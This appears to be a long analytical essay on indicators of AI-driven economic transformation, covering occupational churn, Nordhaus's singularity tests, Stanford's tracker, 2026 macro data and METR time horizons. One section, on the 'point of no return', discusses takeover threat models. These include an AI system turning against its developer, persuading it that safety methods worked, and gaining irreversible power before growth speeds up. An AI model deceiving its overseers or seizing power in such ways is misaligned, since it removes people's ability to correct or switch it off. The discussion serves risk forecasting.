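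TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that 51% of Americans say AI is developing faster than they expected. This is closer to a measure of perceived speed than whether they approve of the pace, but the answer still depends on what they expected, so someone who had correctly predicted very rapid progress would say no.

### Turnover among occupations

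Researchers can avoid opinions altogether by measuring how much people's lives change. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, do this for work. They sort American jobs into 20 groups and add up how much each group's share of employment changes over a decade, whether it rises or falls:

churn = Σ |share at the end − share at the start|

Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% of employment to 9.1%, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Each shift in employment counts twice, once in the group that shrinks and once in the group that grows, so a churn of 20 points means that a tenth of employment has moved between groups.

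By this measure, change has slowed. The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's share fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest since 1880, when the data begin. Yet fear of automation was widespread in the 2010s, when a famous study estimated that computers could soon replace nearly half of all American jobs.

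This seems to contradict Rosa, but churn measures something slightly different. If a nurse becomes a teacher and a teacher becomes a nurse, both lives change a great deal, but churn is zero. Churn also misses changes within an occupation, such as an accountant's move from paper ledgers to spreadsheets and then to AI. And it leaves out the move from farm to city that often came with a new job in the nineteenth century, which probably made change feel even faster then.

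Labor market churn has risen recently. The four years to 2024 looked more disruptive than any four-year period since the 1970s, according to Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), although the effects of AI are hard to separate from those of the pandemic. A later analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale, reported in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was in wide use.

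Occupational turnover is a good measure of how much the labour market has already had to adjust, and the data cover 140 years. But it usually lags far behind technology. Steam-powered machines existed in the early 1800s, but American farmers did not finish mechanising until after they adopted petrol tractors in the 1910s and 1920s.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe rapid change by how many years of ordinary history it would fit into a shorter period. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first atomic test. The Cuban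 missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, nobody would notice. Faster change causes difficulty when some things don't speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each invention and decide what to do about it. A measure of the felt rate of change should do something similar, comparing the speed of events with people's capacity to follow them.

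A century's worth of progress is a vivid unit but hard to use, because there is no agreed way to measure it. MacAskill and Moorhouse include scientific discoveries, weapons, medicines and political ideas, but don't say how to weigh a vaccine against a theorem. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. A mathematician might therefore see a century's worth of progress in a decade while a hospital patient noticed much less.

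As a rough comparison, an economy whose real GDP grows 2% a year becomes about 7.2 times as large in a century. To grow that much in a decade, it would have to grow about 22% a year, which is below the usual threshold for explosive growth. A decade as eventful as the last hundred years might therefore not count as explosive, even if real GDP measured all of the change.

### What would a usable survey need?

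A better survey would separate how fast things are changing from whether people like it, and technology from wars and prices. It would also include things people can count, such as how many of the tools they used at work this week they did not use a year ago, or how many everyday tasks they have had to relearn. These counts can keep rising long after nearly everyone agrees that the world is changing too fast. Pollsters could also ask only about the present, as in the questions Mastroianni and Gilbert studied, and measure the change by comparing answers from year to year.

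Time diaries from the same people would supply the attention weights. The surveys would need to start soon and keep the same wording, because nobody can go back and ask people how 2026 felt at the time.

Habituation is the hardest problem, but survey researchers have a partial remedy. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed a method in which respondents rate both themselves and the same invented person. A survey could describe someone whose employer replaced half of its software last year and whose children now have an AI tutor, and ask how fast that person's life is changing. If people in 2030 say that life is changing much more slowly than people said in 2026, their standards have shifted, and researchers can adjust people's ratings of their own lives to account for it.

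## What do the indicators show in 2026?

Several economic statistics show that American companies are building data centres very quickly in 2026. There is much less evidence that the use of AI has changed the economy as a whole. Output and productivity are growing at ordinary rates, and the indicators that have moved furthest were moving in the same direction long before modern AI.

### Nordhaus's six tests

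In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether computing was about to transform economic growth. He defined an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which progress in computing and AI makes the growth rate rise rapidly. His 2017 draft, which has the same tests, sets the threshold at 20% growth a year.

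Cheap computing alone doesn't speed up the whole economy, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. Its effect depends on how easily firms can use computing in place of these inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. They then spend a larger share of their budget on capital if σ is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1, in which case further progress in computing eventually makes little difference.

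The capital share, α, is the fraction of income paid to owners of machines, software and other capital instead of to workers. In Nordhaus's model, output grows at the rate

g = α × (h + k) + (1 − α) × n

Here h is how fast capital improves, k is how fast its quantity grows and n is how fast the workforce grows. Suppose that each year machines get 10% better and firms own 5% more of them, while the workforce stays the same size. Output grows 6% a year if the capital share is 40% and 12% if it is 80%. Faster growth also lets people build machines more quickly, which raises k and keeps growth accelerating.

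How soon this happens depends heavily on σ. If σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

(effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where effective capital counts both the number of machines and their quality. For the capital share to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio has to rise sixfold, from 2/3 to 4. If σ is 2, effective capital per worker has to grow 36-fold. If σ is 1.25, it has to grow nearly 7,800-fold. Nordhaus simulated an economy with σ at 1.25 and capital that improves 10% a year, and growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages rose very quickly too, even though workers received a shrinking fraction of income.

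These are the six tests and their results in the 2017 draft:

| What to look for | Why | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Otherwise the slow-growing workforce holds back output | Ambiguous, since σ is close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | More of production depends on rapidly improving machines | No, growth peaked in the 1950s |
| A rising capital share | Firms spend more on machines and less on workers | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
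| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Better computers rapidly increase effective capital | No, the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Computers, software and research becoming a larger share of capital | The fastest-improving capital displaces the rest | Yes, but slowly |
| More productivity growth that official statistics miss | New digital products are hard to measure | No |

For the last test, Nordhaus looked at industries that buy computing, such as airlines. If their computers and software had improved much faster than the statistics recorded, their measured productivity would have grown remarkably fast. This had not happened on any broad scale by 2014.

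Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends in a straight line. On this projection, the capital share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. In the simulation, growth passes 20% at that level. Computers, software and research would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus called this kind of projection primitive, and it would miss any sudden acceleration. In the published paper, Nordhaus again tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near.

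Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were moving spending towards slow-growing goods. Among 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, the ones whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. In the 2015 version of Nordhaus's paper, a calculation for 12 well-measured categories gives a similar figure, but it falls to 0.015 points when petrol is excluded. The effect that worries Trammell therefore seems to have been small in the United States so far, although these categories are broad and could hide shifts towards new goods within them.

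### What Stanford kept, dropped and added

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, which Trammell helps to run, follows 12 indicators for the United States. It includes three of Nordhaus's tests, which cover productivity growth, the capital share and information technology's share of capital.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped σ because up-to-date, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also left out productivity growth that official statistics miss, because nobody publishes regular figures for it. The lab hopes to fill this gap with GDP-B.

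It dropped the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. It would rise if companies built many data centres before they could automate much work, and fall later if each machine produced more and more.

Stanford added output growth, labour productivity, the ten-year real interest rate, primary energy use and electricity generation. It counts a higher interest rate as evidence of transformation, partly because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save and partly because automation should make capital more productive. Nordhaus's 2017 draft predicts instead that real interest rates will fall to zero as growth accelerates. That is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's own model, in which output per unit of capital rises without limit and nearly all output goes to the owners of capital. Stanford's choice makes more sense, though many other things also affect interest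 rates.

### Following one dollar down the supply chain

Stanford's most unusual addition is the network-adjusted private capital share. It is the part of each dollar spent on a product that ends up with owners of capital, after counting all the suppliers. Suppose someone spends a dollar on electronics, divided as follows (the numbers are invented):

- The manufacturer pays 30 cents to its workers, keeps 30 cents for the owners of its capital and spends 40 cents on components.
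- The component makers pay 15 cents to workers, keep 15 cents for owners and spend 10 cents on materials.
- The companies that supply the materials pay 4 cents to workers and keep 6 cents for owners.

Owners receive 30 + 15 + 6 = 51 cents, so the network-adjusted share is 51%.

Real supply chains also contain loops. Chip factories use computers, and computers need chips. If an industry pays k of each dollar to owners and spends a on goods from its own industry, its network-adjusted share N satisfies

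N = k + aN, so N = k / (1 − a)

With 30 cents for owners, 30 for workers and 40 for the industry's own goods, N is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

Counting suppliers matters because a company can automate its own work and still depend on its suppliers' workers. Suppose a factory without workers assembles parts that people make by hand, and the parts cost 80 cents per dollar of sales. All of the factory's own income goes to its owners, but their network-adjusted share is only 20%. Stanford treats a share of 100% as a sign that machines can make more machines without human help.

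This has not happened yet. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry, which Stanford also tracks, is below its peak from earlier this century. These shares are useful evidence because they concern the mechanism behind the most extreme forecasts. But a rise would not prove automation, since a chip shortage could also increase the electronics share by raising chipmakers' profits.

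### How an indicator earns its rating

To decide whether a change is unusual, Stanford compares each indicator with thousands of possible histories in which nothing dramatic happened. The procedure has four steps:

- It fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for the fact that an unusually high or low reading tends to persist for a while.
- It uses this model to simulate artificial histories and fits a new trend to each, because the original trend might itself be inaccurate.
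- It simulates the years after 2019 many times. These futures fluctuate around the trend's value in 2010, as if the trend had stopped there.
- It compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

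The choice of 2010 has a large effect on the ratings. Suppose a share was 30% in 1997 and rose by 0.3 percentage points every year, reaching about 34% in 2010 and 39% in 2026. If nearly all the simulated futures stayed between 32% and 36%, Stanford would rate 39% as strong evidence, although the share had risen no faster than before. Stanford does this deliberately, because it also counts a persistent trend as evidence. An indicator that was falling before 2019 faces a harder test, because it has to climb back above its 2010 level.

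These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Indicator | Rating | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not far outside its past range |
| Computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level in the early 2000s |
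| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above average |
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent years |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent years |
| Capital share in the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
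| Highest supply-chain capital share in any industry | Neutral | Flat and below its earlier peak |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Near its average |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral in May. By July, the only rating that had changed was the one for the real interest rate, which had been neutral. The real interest rate has stayed high since then, partly because of heavy government and corporate borrowing.

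### Could this be chance?

An indicator that only fluctuated around its 2010 level would have a 20% chance of being rated mild or strong. If all 12 indicators did this, about 2.4 would be expected to get one of those ratings, including 0.6 rated strong. Six actually got one, including two rated strong. If the indicators were also independent, the probability of six or more would be about 2%.

The 12 indicators are far from independent, so the total is weaker evidence than it looks. Output growth enters both productivity measures, software counts towards two of the capital indicators, and power stations burn much of the primary energy. If the indicators behaved like four groups of three that always moved together, the probability of six or more mild or strong ratings would be about 18%.

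Older trends are a bigger problem than chance, because both indicators rated strong were rising well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nordhaus found that the capital share had been rising since about 1990, and faster since 2000. Software and research grew from 1.5% of all private fixed assets, including houses, in 1960 to 3.5% in 1990 and 5.2% in 2012. These trends don't show that AI has sped up automation, though they may well be part of a long process of automation that AI will speed up.

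It is also unclear how much of the rise in the capital share reflects automation. Nordhaus counted all income other than employees' pay and benefits as capital income, including mineral royalties, self-employed people's earnings, and depreciation (the value that equipment loses as it wears out). His measure for the whole economy also includes income from housing. Some economists he cites think housing or measurement errors explain much of the increase.

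The mild ratings are also uncertain. The equipment indicator fell from 2000 to 2015 and then began to recover, years before the current boom. AI data centres have probably contributed to the latest part of the recovery.

### Growth, productivity and pay in late 2026

The official figures published since July look similar. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. This is fast for the United States, but the economy grew by only about 1.1% in the quarter itself, and the annual rate assumes that pace continues for a year. The annual rate in the second quarter was 1.5%, so the average for the two quarters is about 2.9%.

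The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so productivity growth has not been speeding up along with progress in AI models.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, was more optimistic in February. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. Strong output growth and a large downward revision to job numbers persuaded him that the benefits of AI had begun to appear.

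Brynjolfsson's explanation is a "productivity J-curve". When companies adopt a major new technology, they spend time and money on training and reorganisation. Official statistics count these costs but not most of what they create, so measured productivity falls at first and rises later. The explanation is plausible, and earlier technologies followed this pattern. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts 2025 productivity growth at 2.2% for private business outside farming, and Brynjolfsson's own lab rates productivity growth as neutral. The Decoder adds that spending on AI infrastructure could explain much of the GDP growth he cites.

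Workers' share of income has fallen further. In the third quarter, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production.

Nordhaus's model predicts a falling labour share, but AI could reduce that share without replacing any workers. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, and computer chips lose their value quickly. If a company buys $50 billion of chips that last five years, it has to earn about $10 billion a year to cover their cost. That money counts as capital income even if the owners make no profit. High prices for scarce chips also increase profits relative to wages. Part of the recent fall may therefore come from building data centres rather than from how people use them.

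### Building data centres and using AI

AI has so far affected the American economy most clearly through construction. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that investment in data centres and their equipment has surged. They find that AI's effect on productivity still appears small, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

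Data-centre investment adds less to GDP growth than the total amount spent, because GDP excludes imports and only an increase in investment adds to growth. Suppose companies spend $300 billion more on data centres this year than last, and half of the increase goes on imported equipment. This adds $150 billion to an economy of about $31 trillion, or about half a percentage point of growth. If they spend the same amount next year, it adds nothing to growth that year.

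Data centre construction can also raise labour productivity, because it gives the economy more capital per hour of work. TFP leaves out this effect, so it is a better guide to technological change. But if companies build data centres before they have enough customers, the idle equipment counts as an input while producing little, which lowers TFP.

The boom has also raised prices. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other goods that data centres need have become much more expensive. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Together these increases have raised overall inflation. If part of the rise in software prices reflects better products, statisticians who record it all as inflation will understate real growth.

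The effects of using AI should appear in different indicators, such as TFP, the supply-chain capital shares and employment in jobs that AI can do. Only employment shows much of an effect, mainly among young workers. Stanford and ADP, a payroll company, tracked the same 25,000 firms for the five years to April 2026. After ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, it rose in both groups of occupations, by 1.1% and 2.0%.

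Young workers' employment also fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but showed no clear pattern in those where people mostly work with it. This difference makes AI a more likely cause, but other researchers disagree about how much it explains. Lambert and Schindler, whom Stanford cites, attribute a similar fall in junior hiring to remote work. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same difference between age groups, but it did not depend on whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

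Even if AI caused the whole decline, the effect on national statistics would be tiny. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the workers in Stanford's sample, and the most exposed occupations accounted for 38% of all jobs. If young people were spread across occupations like everyone else, those in the most exposed jobs would be about 2.8% of workers. A fall of 3.8% a year over nearly three and a half years would shrink that group by about 12%, which is only 0.3% of total employment.

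AI use is also still a small part of the economy. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at just 0.037% of the world economy. At that share, doubling the quantity of the company's output would directly add less than 0.04 percentage points to world growth. But Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion by mid-2026, so its weight in the statistics is growing quickly.

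## Would any of these indicators give warning in time?

GDP probably wouldn't give warning in time, because the decisive events could happen while few people outside the AI companies are using the most capable systems. Interest rates and the value of a statistical life (VSL) could move earlier, but only if people anticipated those events. Tests of what AI models can do give the earliest signal, though a model can do well on a test long before it changes anything in the economy.

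### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in 2020 that the date to forecast is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come well before any visible disaster, for instance on the day a company finishes training a system that will later turn against it.

Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of better AI, and each has its own delay. Growth warns people in time only if

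G + g + n < P + p

Here G is the date when AI becomes able to speed up the economy, g is how long it then takes to do so, and n is how long people need to notice. P is the date when AI becomes able to bring about the point of no return, and p is how long that takes. Suppose AI gains both abilities on the same day. If new products and factories take four years, but an AI system needs only two years to gain power that nobody can take back, growth speeds up two years too late. (Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico.)

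Kokotajlo listed many ways this could happen, including these:

- An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction could afford it as an adviser.
- A system might need to win only one argument, by persuading the company that trained it that its safety methods had worked.
- Rival governments could keep their best AI for themselves, so that hardly anyone sells what it produces.
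- AI built for persuasion could damage public debate so badly that people can no longer agree on what to do.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that none of this proves the point of no return comes before growth speeds up. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that the two could be years apart, which seems right. He later made the stronger claim that most of the risk lies in futures where growth speeds up too late.

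He made the same complaint about using growth to define takeoff speed. An AI system that cost $10,000 per hour of thinking could outwit its opponents within months and still be too expensive to change most industries. World output might then take four years to double, so the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's definition.

### Empire before industry

Kokotajlo cited European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. Yet growth in world output did not speed up much until about 1850.

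One reader replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even 0.14% is fast by ancient standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, whereas the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. The reader compared this to the United States doubling its output in 15 years and then again in seven, with the upheaval coming during the second doubling.

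Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries are a better guide than the world total, and that his example was weaker than he had thought. But the example still has some force, because historians worked out these growth rates centuries later, so nobody in 1700 could have looked them up.

### Why keep economic tests at all?

Christiano, who was not persuaded by Kokotajlo's essay, expects output growth to speed up before the point of no return because companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies. They could put a new model to work in the months or years before a much better one replaces it. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47-fold in a year and a half, which shows that customers can adopt AI very quickly, but this has not yet made the whole economy grow faster.

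Economic tests are also hard to fake. A company can train a model to do well on a particular exam, but it can't easily persuade millions of customers to keep paying for something useless. And nobody has to decide in advance which abilities matter, since spending reflects whatever people find worth buying.

Some economic figures would give better warning than GDP. A reader suggested the share prices of AI companies, which Kokotajlo thought would be significantly better, though still not great. A commenter on the online post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* asked which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists. A count of typists would have, but only after employers had stopped hiring them. Counts of workers in other jobs would have the same delay.

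### Reorganising comes first

The productivity J-curve delays AI's effect on output even when companies adopt it willingly. Suppose 100 workers each produce $100,000 a year, or $10 million in all. For two years, five of them stop making products and redesign the company's work around AI. Measured output falls 5%, to $9.5 million a year, although everyone works as many hours as before. The five have created something valuable, but statisticians record almost none of it as investment.

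When they return to their old jobs, the new methods raise everyone's output by 10%, to $11 million. Measured output has now risen 15.8% from its low point, more than the 10% due to the new methods.

Electricity followed this pattern. Electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. At first, many owners just replaced a central steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. AI could shorten the delay if it does much of the reorganising itself, but people still have to agree to the changes.

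### What if AI changes everything except the economy?

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), argues that better software does not solve the problems holding back the largest industries. Local politics limits the supply of housing. Lawsuits and permits delay solar farms and power lines. American law has banned supersonic flight over land for half a century. The cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of how the industry works.

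Dourado expects AI to transform the media, where almost anyone can publish. But media make up only about 2% of world GDP, so doubling their output in a year would add only about 2 percentage points to that year's growth. People also might not want more. Dourado grew up in Portugal with two television channels and now has perhaps a million times as much to watch and read, and another millionfold increase might make no difference to his life.

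A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, thought the chip industry could speed up growth without help from these sectors. The industry would become the main source of faster growth by about 2030 if it grew 100% a year, or by about 2040 if it grew 30% a year. This works only if people keep spending more on chips as chips get cheaper.

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 study of explosive growth, adds that the losers from rapid change will resist it. Airlines and pilots, for example, won't welcome a technology that makes aircraft worthless. Most people already live in countries that have failed to make full use of existing technology, often because of how those countries are governed. Experiments also take time. If an AI physicist needs a larger particle collider to test its theories, it will have to wait for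 someone to build one.

Davidson replied that output could grow a great deal without new kinds of infrastructure. Average output is about $10,000 per person a year, and some people spend over $1 million. Giving everyone what those people buy would raise output 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. This would be harder than it sounds, since rich people buy large houses and other people's time. His stronger example is that AI could supply expert legal, medical and business advice in huge quantities, with a qualified human signing it off, and that places that allowed this would pull ahead of those that didn't.

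Trammell also expects at least one government to let robots work freely, so licensing rules would only delay their use. But he thinks slow adoption and internationally coordinated rules could plausibly hold back growth for two or three decades.

Regulation slows housing and medicine much more than it slows AI research. It could therefore lengthen the time between powerful AI and faster growth, while doing little to postpone the point of no return.

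### How long before statisticians notice?

The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends, so news about early July arrives in late October. The Bureau then revises the figure, sometimes by a lot, as it did for the third quarter of 2026.

Random variation causes a longer delay. Suppose growth in a single quarter, at an annual rate, typically differs from its trend by 2 percentage points. The average of n quarters then typically differs by 2/√n points. To be fairly confident that the trend has changed, an economist might want a change at least twice that large:

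- A rise in trend growth from 2% to 4% takes four quarters to detect, since 2 × 2/√4 = 2.
- A rise from 2% to 3% takes 16 quarters, or four years, since 2 × 2/√16 = 1.

A jump to 30% would be obvious within one quarter, but by then it would hardly count as a warning.

Better data could help, but Coyle wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that many statistical agencies are in disarray, particularly in the United States, and that most policymakers are too cautious about using new sources.

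### AI that stays inside the laboratory

AI companies use their own models to develop better ones, and GDP captures very little of this work. No customer pays for it, so there is no sale to record. Statisticians value a company's in-house research at cost, so if AI lets a laboratory discover twice as much for the same money, the laboratory's measured output stays the same.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days. The company estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

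METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the same question at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the findings. AI capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration is clear only when the comparison includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

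The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of what might slow progress. Still, GDP would miss this kind of change. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research.

### Measuring what models can do

METR also publishes the best-known measure of AI ability, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. A simple version is

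P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person 27/4 hours or less, which is just under seven hours.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At the newer pace, horizons grow about tenfold in the year it might take to detect a doubling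 of GDP growth.

The individual estimates are less precise than the trend suggests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limits.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), objects that the tasks are also unlike real jobs. A computer can score them, mistakes rarely carry a penalty, and they don't involve working with anyone else. METR acknowledges these differences and has added tasks that need more judgement, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

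The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities by combining many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best and above the recent trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The index is good for ranking models and spotting a change of pace, but its points have no natural meaning, so a five-point rise doesn't show how much more useful a model has become.

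In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the length of task AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. These are good reasons not to read a time horizon as the length of job an employer can hand over to AI. They don't show that progress has stalled, since OpenAI's own success rates roughly doubled in seven months.

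### Fast progress, ordinary productivity

Capability tests can reveal an ability before anyone has used it. They don't measure whether people trust the technology, can afford it or are allowed to use it, all of which affect economic figures. Capabilities can therefore grow very fast while productivity barely changes.

A worker might give AI a three-hour task, spend 45 minutes checking the result, and do the whole task by hand if the AI failed. With a 23% success rate, the average time is 0.75 + 0.77 × 3, or 3.06 hours, slightly longer than working without AI. With a 46% success rate, it is 0.75 + 0.54 × 3, or 2.37 hours, a saving of 21%. (The success rates are OpenAI's, and the checking time is invented.) AI progress may therefore save no time at first and a lot later, even if the success rate rises by the same amount each time.

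The effect on overall productivity also depends on how widely people use AI. Suppose AI could help with 40% of all work, people use it for a fifth of that, and it saves 30% of the time. The total saving is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 2.4% of working time. If a much better model leads people to use AI for a quarter of that work instead of a fifth, the saving rises to only 3%. Productivity would rise by about 0.6%, even if the model's time horizon had grown tenfold.

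This also means that ordinary productivity figures, like those of 2026, are weak evidence about what the best models can do, and that a high time horizon is equally weak evidence about next year's GDP.

### Five futures

The table shows how each indicator might behave in five possible futures. The entries come from the models and arguments already described, not from data, and all of them could be wrong. "VSL measure" means the growth in lifetime utility that Trammell and Jones calculate from the VSL and interest rates.

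| Future | Real GDP growth | Long real rates | VSL measure | Energy use | Felt rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control before AI is in wide use | Normal until too late, because few people buy the AI | Up beforehand if investors fear extinction, otherwise unclear | Should fall beforehand if people see the danger, but official figures would lag | Slightly up beforehand, from data centres | Normal until late, unless smaller accidents alarm people |
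| Full automation brings many slow-growing new goods | May jump, then fall back as spending shifts | Little change, because new goods keep extra money valuable | Up, possibly in advance, but official figures would lag by years | Up steeply once machines multiply | Up early, then people get used to it |
| Regulation holds back strong AI | Near normal for years, then up if rules loosen | Up a little in advance if investors expect looser rules | Up a little in advance if people expect to live to see the benefits | Up moderately, as far as permits allow | Up early online and in office work, later elsewhere |
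| Machine industry expands but people consume little more | Up steeply during the expansion, because new machines count as investment | Up steeply if savers can invest in the machines, otherwise little change | Little true change, but a false fall if rates soar | Up steeply after the first few doublings | Slow at first if factories are remote, then fast |
| An investment boom disappoints | Up during construction, then down | Up while companies borrow, then down | Little true change, but a false dip while rates are high | Electricity up, then flat | Up during the excitement, then down |

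Of the five indicators, only interest rates have much chance of moving before people lose control of AI. But investors can react only to what they know, and the best evidence may be inside a few companies. Investors who expected to survive with less wealth or power might save more, which would push rates down. Rates have also tended to fall around the release of new models, so a warning could be hard to recognise.

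Real GDP could grow at an ordinary rate during an AI disaster, but it could also do so if regulators were successfully holding back strong AI, which may be what voters wanted. Capability tests wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, since the models could be equally capable. Someone would have to find out who was using the best models, for what, and whether anyone could still switch them off.

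Energy use would be most useful as an indicator if automation brought many new goods, because it would rise sharply even if measured growth slowed. But the rise would come during the transformation, too late to give warning.

If robots mostly built more robots, GDP would soar while people's homes, meals and health stayed much the same. The effect on interest rates would depend on who could invest in the machines. If the stock of machines doubled every year and anyone could buy a share, hardly anyone would lend to the government at 3%, but ordinary savers might still accept that rate if a few companies kept all the machines for themselves.

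The most likely source of a false alarm is an AI investment boom that disappoints. While companies were still building, growth, interest rates and electricity use could all rise, just as they might at the start of a real transformation. Test scores could keep rising too, if models improved in ways that customers didn't need. Idle equipment would be a better sign that the boom was failing. New data centres would keep opening, but AI companies' revenue and the electricity used per unit of capacity would stop growing or fall.
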